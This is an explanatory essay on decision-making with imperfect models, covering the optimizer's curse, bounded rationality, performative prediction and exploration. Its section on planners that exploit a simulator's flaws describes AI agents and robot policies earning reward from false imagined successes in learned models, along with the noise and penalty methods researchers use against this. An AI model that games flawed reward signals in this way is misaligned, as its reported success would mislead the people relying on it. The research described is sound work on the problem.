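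Tuning perception to a goal can help achieve it. Suppose an animal chooses between two territories, whose water levels are independently 1, 2, 3 or 4 with equal probability. It survives at levels 2 and 3, but dies of thirst at level 1 and drowns at level 4. Its eyes can distinguish only two kinds of territory. If they separate low water (1 or 2) from high water (3 or 4), both kinds are equally dangerous and the animal survives half the time. If they separate suitable levels (2 or 3) from unsuitable ones (1 or 4), the animal can't tell too little water from too much, but it survives whenever at least one territory is suitable, which is 75% of the time.

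Prakash and colleagues compare two general strategies. The "truth" strategy takes each sensory signal, infers the single most probable state of the world and acts on the fitness payoff of that state. The "fitness-only" strategy acts on the expected payoff given the signal. They prove that if all possible payoff functions and prior probabilities count equally, the probability that fitness-only strictly dominates truth is at least

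(n − 3)/(n − 1),

where n is the number of possible perceptions. This is 80% for 11 perceptions and 98% for 101. In an evolving population, the dominant strategy would drive the other to extinction.

The theorem depends heavily on its definition of the truth strategy. Suppose an animal hears a rustle that is wind with probability 0.9 and a predator with probability 0.1. Under the truth strategy, the animal concludes that the rustle is wind and ignores the possibility of a predator. Under the fitness-only strategy, it flees if being eaten is bad enough. But an animal that knew the true probabilities and weighed the payoffs would make the same choice as under fitness-only, so it would do exactly as well while having an accurate picture of its situation. The theorem therefore counts against acting on a single best guess, but not against having accurate probabilities.

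Another assumption is that payoffs bear no particular relation to the structure of the world. Counting all payoff functions equally means including many in which neighbouring water levels have very different effects on survival. It is unclear how closely these resemble the payoffs that animals face.

Each comparison also uses one fixed payoff function, whereas most animals have several needs. Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues (2022), in *Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations*, argue that having several needs changes the result. Someone may want a stick for a campfire and later for self-defence, but the stick doesn't look completely different when the goal changes, so one perceptual system has to serve both goals. In their evolutionary simulations, the difference between perceptions tuned to fitness and accurate ones disappeared as the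 number of independent goals grew.

The water example works the same way. Suppose the animal sometimes needs to bathe, and only levels 3 and 4 are deep enough. Eyes that separate low water from high water now give a 75% chance of success, while eyes tuned to survival give only 50%. To get 75% for both needs, the animal has to distinguish levels 2 and 3 from levels 1 and 4, and also levels 3 and 4 from levels 1 and 2. Together, these two distinctions identify all four water levels.

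This argument assumes that perception stays the same when the goal changes. An animal whose eyes could switch between the two distinctions would meet each need 75% of the time without ever being able to tell all four levels apart. The argument also supports accuracy only about features that affect some goal. If the water's colour never mattered to the animal, adding more needs that depend on the water level would not force it to see the colour.

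## How choosing and acting expose a model's errors

A model can do well in a test on past data and still mislead the agent that uses it. The test averages over all the model's errors, but an agent that picks the option with the highest predicted value is especially likely to pick one whose value the model overestimates. Smith and Winkler named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006).

### Why the best-looking option disappoints

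Suppose an investor compares several projects that are all truly worth 0. Each estimate has a random, normally distributed error with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so no individual estimate is too high on average. But the investor picks the project with the highest estimate, and that estimate rises with the number of projects:

| Number of projects | Average estimate for the chosen project |
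|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 2.51 |

The chosen project is still worth 0, so the investor can expect to be disappointed by the whole amount.

Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof that the chosen option's estimate is on average at least as high as its true value, even when the options differ in true value. The chosen option has the highest estimate, so its estimate is at least as high as the one for the truly best option. The best option's estimate equals its true value on average, and the chosen option can't be worth more than the best one.

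The disappointment is smaller when one option is clearly better, because errors then rarely change which option is chosen. If the true values of two options differ by d, the average disappointment is 0.56 × exp(−d²/4), which is 0.44 when d is 1 and 0.06 when d is 3. Smith and Winkler published wrong numbers for a similar example with three options, but their 2007 correction shows the same pattern. Errors that all the options share also do less harm. If an oil company overestimates the oil in a field, every plan for developing the field may look too good, but this doesn't favour the plans that also look too good for other reasons.

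If the projects are all equally good, the investor may be disappointed by the chosen one but loses nothing by choosing it. The curse does harm when some estimates are less reliable than others. Suppose there is also a safe project that the investor knows is worth exactly 1. With ten uncertain projects, the one with the highest estimate looks better than the safe one 82% of the time, and the investor who chooses it ends up with 1 less than the safe project would have given. With 100 uncertain projects, this happens almost every time, so considering more projects makes the investor's results worse even though each estimate is as accurate as before.

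### When shrinking the estimates helps

Smith and Winkler correct for this by combining each estimate with a prior estimate of what such options are usually worth. If the true values of the uncertain projects are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation t, then by Bayes' rule the investor should multiply each raw estimate by t²/(t² + 1).

If t is 1, the investor halves every estimate. The highest of ten raw estimates averages 2.18, and half of that is 1.09, which is the chosen project's average true value. Each halved estimate equals the average true value of projects with that raw estimate, so choosing the highest one adds no bias, and the investor is no longer disappointed on average.

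Halving all the estimates doesn't change which uncertain project looks best, but it changes how that project compares with the safe one. When every uncertain project is really worth 0, an investor who assumes t is 0.5 keeps only a fifth of each raw estimate. An uncertain project then needs a raw estimate above 5 to look better than the safe project, and raw estimates that high almost never occur.

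The remedy can fail if the prior differs from the true distribution of values. An investor who assumes that t is 3 keeps 90% of each raw estimate and still rejects the safe project 76% of the time. Some methods are less sensitive to such mistakes. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, 2025) reports a correction that performed well in simulations even when its assumptions about sampling and selection were false.

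Ben-Haim questions where the investor would get the prior and suggests a rule that doesn't need one. The investor sets a minimum acceptable result, then chooses the option whose estimate could be too high by the largest multiple of its typical error without the result falling below that minimum. Suppose the minimum is 0.5. A project with an estimate of 1 and a typical error of 0.1 could fall short of its estimate by five times its typical error, while one with an estimate of 1.54 and a typical error of 1 could fall short by only about one times its typical error. The investor would therefore choose the first project. If the minimum were 1.2, the investor would choose the second, because the first project's estimate is below 1.2. The choice depends on the minimum, so the investor still has to decide what result is good enough.

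### Planners that exploit a simulator's flaws

A planner that uses a learned model may compare thousands of plans, so it has many chances to find one whose predicted reward is too high. Training a policy inside the model can have the same effect, because each small change that raises the predicted reward moves the policy closer to the model's errors. AI researchers call this model exploitation.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines a model as exploitable if it ranks at least one pair of policies in the reverse of their true order. The paper proves that almost every imperfect model is exploitable when the agent can make arbitrarily small changes to its policy. The only exceptions are models that match the true ranking of all the policies exactly, and trivial cases where every policy is equally good in the model or in reality.

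If a small change to a policy raises the reward in the model but lowers it in reality, the model ranks the new policy above the old one even though the new one is actually worse. If no policy has such a change, the same changes are improvements in the model and in reality, so all the policies are ranked the same way in both. The result holds even if the agent considers only policies that are close to the best.

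The two policies might differ by only a tiny amount, so the paper also calculates how far ahead an agent can plan without large reversals. In the example of the fisherman's boats, the total transition error is 0.01. If rewards are between 0 and 1 per step and the agent plans at most 15 steps ahead, no policy can score more than 1 higher than another in the model but more than 1 lower in reality. For reversals of more than 10, the limit is 50 steps.

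In an early practical case, *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained a network to imitate a video game in which monsters throw fireballs, then trained an agent entirely inside this imitation. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) quotes their warning that such an agent can easily find a policy that works in the model but fails in the real game, usually because it reaches situations unlike the model's training data.

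To make the model's errors harder to exploit, Ha and Schmidhuber increased the randomness of its predictions. An agent trained in a noisier model survived for an average of 918 time steps in the model and 1,092 in the real game, where 750 counted as success. The noisier model was therefore harder than the real game. An agent can learn well from a model that is inaccurate in this way, because a policy that depends on one precise quirk of the model is less likely to work when noise is added.

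Robot training has the same problem. *WoVR* (2026) describes how errors early in a long imagined rollout can produce a convincing video of a success that would not have happened, and training then rewards the policy for it. To limit this, WoVR starts many rollouts near the decisive moments of a task, so errors have less time to build up.

*HaWMPO* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instead reduced the reward for imagined successes that looked unreliable. A second network gave each piece of predicted video an unreliability score H, and the method multiplied the reward by 1 − αH, where α sets the strength of the penalty. On a simulated benchmark, the robot policy succeeded 48.7% of the time before training in the learned model. Training with two earlier methods raised this to 56.8% and 60.9%, and training with the penalty raised it to 63.7%.

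Training in a flawed model helped even without the penalty. On a real robot, the policy succeeded in 27 of 40 attempts before training, 29 after training with WoVR's method and 32 with the penalty. The three extra successes are weak evidence that the penalty itself helped. The best penalty strength also varied between tasks, since a penalty that is too weak lets false successes through and one that is too strong discards useful experience.

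Before any training takes place, researchers can measure the errors that policies could exploit. *DreamTrue* (2026) compared predicted and actual results for 240 action sequences from four robot policies. The models it used for comparison often showed failed grasps as successes. According to the line fitted to their predictions, a policy that succeeds 10% of the time appears to succeed 18% of the time, while one that succeeds 90% of the time appears to succeed 91%. The overestimate is largest for bad policies, as in the pattern that ProWorld tried to correct. DreamTrue's own model reduced the average error in predicted success rates from 12.9 percentage points to 7.1.

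A good result on such a test may not hold once the policy changes. *WoVR+* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.97 between success rates in a learned model and on a real robot, across six combinations of task and policy. But the researchers measured this before they trained any policy in the model. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) notes that a fixed simulator fails most often on the states that a changed policy visits. It describes a system, World-VLA-Loop, that keeps updating the model with the new policy's attempts.

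In practice, a planner doesn't always exploit its model's errors. *Dream-MPC* (2026) found only small differences between predicted and actual rewards on one simulated task, and attributed this to a short prediction horizon and replanning at every step.

### What an agent never tries

When an agent overrates an action, it usually takes that action and can learn from the disappointing result. But it avoids an action it underrates, so it may never get the evidence that would correct the mistake.

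The simplest example is a two-armed bandit, a choice between two slot machines. The left machine pays 1 half the time. The right machine pays 1 with probability 0.8, but the player is certain that the probability is 0.2, so she always plays the left. After thousands of rounds, she can predict the left machine's results as well as anyone could, with an average log loss of 1 bit, the entropy of a fair coin flip. Yet her regret, the average payoff she misses by not playing the right machine, is 0.3 per round. Game theorists call beliefs like hers self-confirming, because they lead her to collect only data consistent with them, and so testing her beliefs on her past data would not reveal the error.

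A less certain player might try the other machine. Suppose she thinks there is a 30% chance that the right machine pays with probability 0.8, and that otherwise it pays with probability 0.2. Its expected payout is 0.38, so trying it once costs her 0.12 on average. If it pays, her estimate of its expected payout rises to 0.58 and she switches. The chance of switching adds 0.03 to her expected payout in each later round, so trying the machine is worthwhile if she has more than four rounds left afterwards. But if she thinks there is only a 1% chance that the right machine is the better one, it would have to pay four times in a row before she preferred it, so she won't try it unless she has many rounds left.

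Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, prove that even an ideal Bayesian agent can get stuck in this way. They study AIXI, a theoretical agent that no computer could run exactly. AIXI gives every computable environment a prior probability, updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward.

For any computable policy, however poor, Leike and Hutter construct what they call a dogmatic prior. It gives most of its probability to an environment in which everything is normal as long as the agent follows that policy, but the first departure leads to zero reward forever. While the agent follows the policy, this environment makes exactly the same predictions as the agent's other hypotheses taken together, so nothing the agent observes can make it seem less likely. If the environment has a probability of 99%, and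 rewards are scaled so that the most the agent could ever get is 1, departing from the policy is worth at most 0.01. The agent will follow the policy for as long as it expects to get more than that by doing so.

For example, an agent that earns a point for every bit it predicts correctly could keep following a policy that gets only every third bit right, even as its beliefs about the value of that policy converge to the truth. Random guessing would get half the bits right.

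This prior is artificial, as Leike and Hutter acknowledge, so the theorem doesn't show that ideal agents would usually get stuck. But they point out that nobody has found a satisfactory way to identify the natural priors. The result doesn't hold for an agent that cares only about its next reward, because a threat of future disaster doesn't deter it. And if an agent considers only Markov decision processes in which no mistake is permanent, and looks further and further ahead, it eventually does as well as possible.

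### The price of exploration

The obvious remedy is to try actions that look bad. *Embedded Agency* describes epsilon-exploration, in which the agent takes every action with at least a small probability. If the slot-machine player chose a machine at random in one round out of ten, she would play the right machine about 50 times in 1,000 rounds, enough to easily tell a probability of 0.8 from one of 0.2. If the machine turned out to be the bad one, she would lose about 15 of the 500 points she could have expected.

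The experiments need to be deliberate. *Embedded Agency* describes an agent that always takes the left path and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. Such an agent may expect bad results from going right simply because it expects to be damaged whenever it does.

Exploration does much more harm when mistakes are permanent. Leike and Hutter discuss BayesExp, an agent designed by Tor Lattimore, which adds exploration to Bayesian planning. Its average shortfall from the best achievable reward shrinks to zero in every computable environment. But this requires taking actions that, by its own estimate, are very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous.

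The guarantee is also less attractive than it seems, because it compares the agent only with the best it could do from its current situation. An agent can satisfy it by entering a trap with very low rewards and no way out, because once inside, it can easily do as well as any agent could there.

Whether an agent should be optimistic or pessimistic about what it hasn't tried depends on whether it can explore and learn from the results. As *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* explains, the learning algorithm that Kearns and Singh analysed drives the agent towards parts of the environment it knows little about. MOReL, a method for learning from a fixed set of recordings, instead treats very uncertain moves as leading to a state that the agent can't leave. This resembles a dogmatic prior, but it makes sense for an agent that can't collect more data before it acts, because optimism would lead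 it to act where the model is wrong.

### Predictions that change what they predict

Past data can also mislead an agent because its predictions change later outcomes. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. In the paper's example, a bank predicts that a borrower has a high risk of default and charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. The borrower doesn't need to know the bank's prediction for this to happen, whereas Ann changed her move because she knew what Bob had learned.

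Suppose 16% of a group of borrowers would default at the lowest interest rate, and each percentage point of predicted risk leads the bank to raise the rate enough to add 0.2 points to the actual risk. A model trained on loans at the lowest rate predicts 16%, but when the bank sets rates using this prediction, 19.2% default. If the bank retrains the model on the new loans, it predicts 19.2%, and 19.84% default. Further retraining brings the prediction to 20%, and 20% then default.

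Perdomo and colleagues call such a prediction performatively stable, meaning that it is the best prediction for the data that result from acting on it. But it may not give the best score, let alone the best result:

| Predicted risk | Actual default rate | Average Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 16% | 0.160 |
| 10% | 18% | 0.154 |
| 16% | 19.2% | 0.156 |
| 20% | 20% | 0.160 |

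The prediction of 20% is the only one that comes true. The prediction of 10% has the best score, so it is what Perdomo and colleagues call performatively optimal. It is wrong by 8 percentage points, but it scores better than the 20% prediction because it leads to fewer defaults, and rarer events are easier to predict. The prediction of 0% leads to the fewest defaults. None of these is necessarily the most profitable for the bank, because its profit also depends on the interest it charges.

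A forecaster who cares only about the score may benefit from making the world more predictable. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a coin whose bias depends on the forecast. With one choice of numbers, a forecast of 75% heads exactly matches the real probability, but a forecast of 83% gets a better score because it raises the real probability to 77%, making the coin less random.

Repeated retraining provably leads to a stable prediction if outcomes respond weakly enough to predictions and the scoring rule meets certain technical conditions. Under similar conditions, the stable prediction is also close to the one with the best score. But the score measures predictive error, so this doesn't guarantee a good result for a bank that uses the predictions or for its borrowers.

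If outcomes respond too strongly to predictions, retraining may never settle. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) gives the example of a disease forecast that prompts drastic public health measures and then looks wrong. Suppose 100,000 people would fall ill without any measures, and each predicted case prompts measures that prevent half a case. A forecast of 100,000 would lead to 50,000 cases. Forecasters who retrained on each outcome would predict 50,000 next, then 75,000, eventually settling at about 66,700, which would come true. If each predicted case prevented a whole case, their forecasts would alternate between 100,000 and zero forever.

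The forecast of 100,000 cases was double the actual number, but it led to fewer cases than the forecast that comes true. Health officials can make a forecast that is both accurate and useful by predicting 100,000 cases without measures and 50,000 with them. A bank could similarly predict the default rate at each interest rate, then choose the rate that best serves its goals. Both would be using a full world model, which predicts the effects of their own actions. Perdomo and colleagues assume that decision-makers generally don't know these effects, and records of past loans provide little evidence about interest rates the bank has never charged.

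More than one prediction can even prove accurate when the prediction itself affects the outcome. If depositors believe a forecast that their bank will fail, they may withdraw their money and cause it to fail, whereas the bank may survive if they believe a forecast that it will. Either forecast could therefore prove correct, but only the forecast of survival would save the depositors' money. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows more generally that predictors can shape outcomes while making predictions that no efficient test could distinguish from the truth.

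## When a better model costs more than it returns

A bank could set better interest rates if it could predict how borrowers would respond to each one, but the experiments and analysts needed to make those predictions cost money. Good's theorem assumes that information is free and that thinking takes no time. Real agents have limited data, memory and computing power, so a more accurate model can leave them worse off once you count the resources it takes.

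### Settling for good enough

The economist Herbert Simon, in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), objected that classical theories of choice require people to attach a definite value, and often a probability, to every possible outcome. He saw no evidence that anyone does this in complicated situations. He suggested that people often set an aspiration level, the lowest result they would find satisfactory, and take the first option they find that meets it. Economists call this satisficing, and they call the wider study of choice under such limits bounded rationality. According to Competition Policy International, the term "bounded rationality" first appeared in Simon's work in 1957.

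Satisficing can greatly reduce how much an agent has to predict. Simon estimated that the next sixteen moves from a middle-game chess position could be played in about 10²⁴ ways. By looking for a good move instead of the best one, he had to examine fewer than 100 lines in each of two positions. A player who does this only needs to recognise clearly won positions, not grade every position precisely. The method fails if too few won positions can be clearly recognised as won.

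Simon also discussed a person selling a house who has to accept or refuse each offer before seeing the next. Suppose one offer arrives on each of three days, each equally likely to be anywhere between $10,000 and $20,000, and the seller must take the last one if they refuse the others. The best rule is to accept an offer if it exceeds the average price the seller would get by waiting. Under this rule, the seller accepts anything above $16,250 on the first day and $15,000 on the second, and gets $16,953 on average. A seller who accepts anything above $15,000 on both days averages $16,875. If working out the best rule costs more than $78, the seller is better off using the simpler one.

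The seller's minimum price still matters, since a seller who holds out for $19,000 on the first two days averages only $15,855. But as Simon observed, calculating the best minimum takes nearly complete information about the probabilities of later offers. He expected a seller without this information to start with a high price and adjust it as offers came in.

### How much thinking is worth doing

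Deciding how carefully to think about a price also takes thought. In 1991, Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald defined the value of a computation, which resembles the value of information. *Learning to select computations* (2017) describes it as the expected improvement in the decision from doing the computation and then continuing optimally, minus the utility lost by computing.

For example, suppose a navigator knows a route that half the time gets her home before the tide turns. A new route would succeed either a third or two-thirds of the time, with equal probability. She can simulate voyages along the new route, and the simulated voyages succeed as often as real ones would. *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2014) analyses a choice with these probabilities.

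If the first simulation succeeds, the new route's estimated chance of success rises from 1/2 to 5/9, so she would take it. If the simulation fails, she would keep to the old route. One simulation therefore raises her average chance of getting home in time from 0.5 to 0.528. If getting home in time is worth 1, running just one simulation is worthwhile if it costs less than 0.028.

If each simulation reduces the value of the result by 0.005, she should keep simulating until the numbers of successes and failures differ by two. This takes 3.6 simulations on average and gives her a 55% chance of getting home in time, so the result is worth 0.532 after the reduction. Knowing for certain how good the new route is would give her a 58% chance, but the extra simulations would reduce the result's value by more than they added.

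Hay and colleagues prove that the best policy performs, on average, no more computations than the value of perfect information divided by the cost of one computation. In this example, that limit is about 17. A single run has no fixed limit, because successes and failures could keep cancelling out.

A simpler rule values each computation as if it were the last. After one successful simulation, a failure in the next would only make the two routes look equally good, so no single further simulation could improve the navigator's choice. Under this rule, she would stop there and get 0.523 on average. Hay and colleagues explain that the rule tends to stop too early because changing one's mind often takes more than one computation. They also prove that more computing is worthwhile whenever the rule calls for it.

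The rule can still be useful. In *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, Russell and Wefald (1989) showed that the rule's assumption does not hold in general, but they used the rule in a program that plays Othello. The program soundly beat a standard search method that evaluated positions in the same way, and it examined significantly fewer positions.

Simulation also changes which options are worth examining. A gambler who tries a bad slot machine loses money, but simulating a bad route takes no more computation than simulating a good one. Hay and colleagues therefore argue that search methods designed for slot machines devote too little computation to options that currently look poor.

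The navigator's stopping rule also took some calculation, and in harder problems such calculations can use up all the time they were supposed to save. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), note that choosing the best computations is often harder than the original decision. They propose judging an agent by its whole program. An agent is bounded optimal if its program does as well in its environment as any program its machine could run. This standard rules out a chess program that would always find the right move but take 10⁵⁰ times too long. It also lets a designer work out a good stopping rule once for many decisions.

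Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, avoid the regress in another way. Their agent searches at random until its resources run out, without reasoning about its limits, and an observer describes how its choices depend on those resources. In one example, the agent draws numbers between 1 and 10 and keeps the highest. High numbers are rare, and each draw reduces its payoff by 0.02. The agent does best with about 35 draws, even though that gives it only about an even chance of seeing a 10.

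### Putting a price on information

Economists have also studied what a person should notice when attention is limited. *Implications of Rational Inattention* (Sims, 2003) treats attention as a communication channel with limited capacity. A person can choose what to learn, but the mutual information between the world and what they perceive can't exceed that capacity. A related approach sets no fixed limit but subtracts utility for each bit of information.

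Ortega and Braun charge for departures from a default policy, which is how the agent would act without thinking. If the default gives option x a probability of p₀(x), and the option is worth U(x), the agent chooses the probabilities p(x) that maximise

Σ p(x)U(x) − (1/b) Σ p(x) ln(p(x)/p₀(x)).

The second sum is the KL divergence from the default policy, measured with natural logarithms, so one unit is about 1.44 bits. The number b measures the agent's resources, and a larger b means a smaller penalty for each unit of information. The best policy multiplies each default probability by e^(bU(x)), then rescales the results to add up to 1. This is often called the free-energy rule, because the same formula appears in thermodynamics.

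Suppose one option is worth 1 and the other 0, and the default picks each half the time:

| b | Chance of picking the better option | Information used, in bits | Value after paying for information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.16 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 1.00 | 0.93 |

With b = 3, picking the better option every time would reduce the payoff by 0.23, leaving a net value of 0.77. The agent does slightly better by accepting a 5% chance of a mistake.

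The same rule determines which details are worth modelling. Suppose a captain with b = 3 must choose between two channels and then between two berths. The right channel is worth 1 more than the wrong one, and the right berth is worth only 0.1 more. The captain should use 0.72 bits on the channel and 0.016 bits on the berth, which is enough to pick the right berth only 57% of the time. Always picking the right berth would add 0.05 to the average result, but the penalty for the information needed would be 0.23. The captain should use no information on a fact that affects neither choice, such as the colour of the harbour lights.

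If the default is the captain's average behaviour over many voyages, the average KL divergence from it equals the mutual information between the situation and the captain's action. In that case, Ortega and Braun penalize the same quantity that Sims limits.

A good default can be worth more than extra resources. If the captain's habit picks the right channel 90% of the time, b = 1 gives a net value of 0.93, the same as b = 10 with an even default. The captain then needs little information about the current voyage, because the habit already reflects what happened on earlier ones.

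Ortega and Braun derive their charge from a few assumptions, including that the charges for successive steps add up and that making a less likely event happen carries a higher charge. But the charge doesn't measure how long a calculation takes. White has 20 possible first moves in chess, so picking one takes at most 4.3 bits, but proving which is best could take an enormous amount of computing. Ortega and Braun leave the connection to computing time and memory for future work.

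### Why limited data can favour a cruder model

Limited data can make a detailed model worse than a simple one, even if the agent has unlimited time to think. A simple model may have bias, a systematic error caused by its simplifications. A detailed model usually has more variance, because chance patterns in a small sample affect its predictions more. The average squared error of an estimate is its squared bias plus its variance.

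Suppose catches in two fishing grounds vary from day to day with a standard deviation of 10 kg, and the northern ground really averages 2 kg more than the southern one. A fisherman wants to estimate the average catch in each. He can average the records from each ground separately, or use one average for both. The single average is wrong by 1 kg in each ground even with perfect data, but it draws on twice as many records:

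| Days of records from each ground | Squared error with separate averages | Squared error with one average |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 6 |
| 50 | 2 | 2 |
| 200 | 0.5 | 1.25 |

With fewer than 50 days of records, the fisherman gets more accurate estimates by using a single average for both grounds, even though the grounds differ. But a single average can't help him choose between them. With ten days of records, he can identify the better ground 67% of the time by comparing separate averages. If he only has to choose where to fish, he should use the separate averages, even though they are less accurate.

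Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009), in *Homo Heuristicus*, argue that people often do well because they use simple rules that ignore information. One such rule, take-the-best, can predict which of two cities is larger. It checks clues in order of reliability, such as whether a city has a team in the top football league, and relies on the first clue that distinguishes the cities. Across 20 data sets, take-the-best on average fitted known cases less well than multiple regression, which weighs all the clues together, but predicted new cases better.

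Investing is a demanding test of simple rules because an investor has to decide how much to put into each asset, as well as which assets are best. *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification* (DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal, 2009) compared 14 methods of optimising a portfolio with the rule of splitting money equally among the assets. Across seven data sets, none of the 14 was consistently better than the equal split. Using figures typical of the American stock market, the paper calculated that standard optimisation would need about 3,000 months (250 years) of data to beat the equal split with 25 assets, and about 6,000 months (500 years) with 50.

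An optimiser needs so much data partly because it has many quantities to estimate. For 25 assets, these are 25 average returns and 325 variances and covariances, which describe how returns vary and move together. If an asset's monthly return has a standard deviation of 8%, ten years of data still leave a typical error of 0.7 percentage points in its average monthly return, which can be as large as the average. The optimiser then puts most money into the assets whose returns it overestimates, as the optimizer's curse predicts. An investor who splits money equally doesn't use these estimates, so errors in them don't affect the portfolio.

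A Bayesian could reply that the mistake is trusting the data too much, and that a model with a suitable prior would recover the simple rule whenever the simple rule was best. In the fishing example, suppose the fisherman expects the grounds to differ by about 2 kg in either direction (a normal prior with a standard deviation of 2). With ten days of records, he would count only a sixth of the difference he observed, and with 200 days, four-fifths of it. His squared error would be 5.8, 1.5 and 0.45 in the three rows of the table, lower than with either of the other methods. In the first row, the only one where the simple rule beats the detailed model, his error is slightly lower than the simple rule's.

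The reply is right in principle, but, as with the optimizer's curse, the correction depends on how good the prior is. If the fisherman expected differences of about 20 kg, his squared error with ten days of records would be 9.5, much worse than with a single average. Several of the 14 methods that DeMiguel and colleagues tested were Bayesian, and those didn't consistently beat equal shares either. Another prior might, but an investor would have to find it with the limited data available.

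Exact Bayesian reasoning can also take too much computing. The fishing example needs only a few multiplications, but a forecaster who doesn't know which of 30 clues matter would have to average over about a billion possible sets of clues. Faster approximations exist, but they introduce errors. For someone who has to answer in a few seconds, take-the-best may be the most accurate method available, even if a Bayesian calculation would eventually give a better answer.

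### When the truth is not among the hypotheses

Many guarantees for Bayesian learners assume that the truth is one of the hypotheses under consideration. An agent too small to store a complete description of its world can't satisfy this assumption, so it lacks a number of these guarantees, as *Embedded Agency* explains. AIXI avoids the problem only because it is outside its environment and has unlimited computing power.

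Learning can even make an agent's results worse when none of its hypotheses is true. In the earlier example, a machine produces ten random bits a day, and the agent earns a reward only for correctly predicting the tenth. Suppose the agent has room for just two hypotheses and at first considers them equally likely. Model A again predicts the first nine bits with certainty, but now always gives the tenth a 60% chance of being 1. Model B is still certain about the tenth bit and treats the other nine as coin flips.

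On the first day, the agent averages the two models' predictions for the tenth bit. Model B predicts the bit with certainty, while Model A gives 1 a probability of only 0.6, so the average favors Model B's prediction and the agent wins. Model A gave that day's ten bits a probability of 0.4 or 0.6, depending on the tenth bit, while Model B gave them 1/512. By Bayes' rule, the agent is now more than 99% sure of Model A. From the second day on, it guesses 1 every time and wins only half the time.

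The agent has updated correctly, and Model A is the better predictor overall. A third hypothesis that combined the two models' strengths would have predicted every bit and quickly displaced Model A, but the agent had no room for it. An agent in this position needs some way to favour hypotheses that help with its goals, such as the models tailored to one goal described earlier. *Embedded Agency* lists as an open problem how to build good world models that fit inside an agent much smaller than the world.

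### Stored answers and partial models

An agent with little memory may do better by storing what to do than by storing how the world works. Suppose a city has 4,000 intersections, each connected to at most four others. A driver who only goes to the airport can memorise one turn for each intersection, which is 4,000 facts. A street map would take up to 16,000 facts, and the driver would also have to plan a route for every trip. But a driver who might go to any intersection would have to memorise about 16 million turns without a map, so the map would take far less memory.

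Stored responses work well when situations recur, or when an action that worked in one situation usually works in similar ones. A model becomes more valuable when new situations are often too different from anything in memory. It also helps when the environment changes. If a street closes, a driver with a map can delete one connection and plan around it, while a driver with memorised turns may have to relearn many of them. Some devices need neither a model nor many stored responses, because they can correct each error as they measure it.

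A partial model falls between a full world model and a fixed list of actions. It predicts only the results of certain actions or only certain features of the world. *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (Khetarpal, Comanici et al., 2026) studies models limited to an agent's affordances, which are the actions likely to have their intended result in a given state. For example, a robot arm can pick up a block next to it, but not one across the room.

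Planning can be much faster when an agent considers only afforded actions. Suppose a robot has 20 possible actions at each step, and only one sequence of four actions completes its task. Trying sequences at random would take 160,000 attempts on average. If the robot considers only five afforded actions at each step, including the right one, the average falls to 625.

If the list omits a necessary action, however, the robot never succeeds. Khetarpal and colleagues therefore reserve a small probability for actions that aren't on the list. With 10% reserved at each step, the search takes about 950 attempts when the list is complete and about 26,000 when it lacks one necessary action. They also give a method that adjusts the reserved probability automatically and, for a sequence of four actions, needs at most about 30 times as many attempts as the best setting.

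Khetarpal and colleagues also prove that if an agent reliably completes long sequences of tasks, its policy must encode approximate transition probabilities for its afforded actions. The typical error in these probabilities shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the sequence length. The result places no such limit on the error for other actions, so a very capable agent may model them poorly.

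In one set of experiments, a simulated robot arm had to move blocks close together, and a large language model predicted the results of its actions. With three blocks and the full model, the planner found no rewarding state within its limit of four simulations, and the robot never finished the task within ten steps. With a partial model, the robot finished in five steps on average. With five blocks, the average reward was 1.56 with the partial model and 0.79 with the full one. With seven blocks, it was 0.21 with the partial model and −0.84 with the full one. These are averages over only four runs, and the results with seven blocks varied widely.

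The partial model didn't reduce computation in the three-block task. The planner called the language model 43 times on average, compared with 40 for the full model, because the language model also had to list the afforded actions. When a program supplied a correct list instead, the planner needed only 16 calls and the robot finished in two steps. The researchers also wrote general rules to help the language model make its list, such as that a block can move only if nothing is on top of it. Some of the improvement may therefore come from human knowledge about blocks.

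In a separate test, Khetarpal and colleagues gave the planner a perfect simulator and varied the accuracy of the list. The planner failed badly when the list was wrong and it could run only a limited number of simulations.

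## Feedback loops that work without predicting

Some devices need even less than a partial model. A thermostat is a regulator, a device that holds a variable near a target despite disturbances. The common on-off kind has only a sensor, two thresholds, a switch and a heater. For example, the switch might turn the heater on below 20 °C and off above 21 °C. Between those temperatures, the heater stays as it was, which keeps it from switching every few seconds.

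The thermostat needs no forecast of the weather or of visitors. If six guests arrive, the room reaches 21 °C sooner and the heater stays off for longer. If the night turns cold, the room drops to 20 °C sooner and the heater comes on more often. The sensor measures only the combined effect of guests and cold air on the temperature, which is all the heater has to correct.

The thermostat does depend on some facts about its surroundings. Turning the heater on has to warm the room, and the heater must be able to add heat faster than the room loses it on the coldest day. The heat also has to start and stop arriving without much delay. If the radiators keep warming the room by 0.1 °C a minute for ten minutes after the switch turns them off, the temperature climbs another 1 °C, to 22 °C, before it starts to fall.

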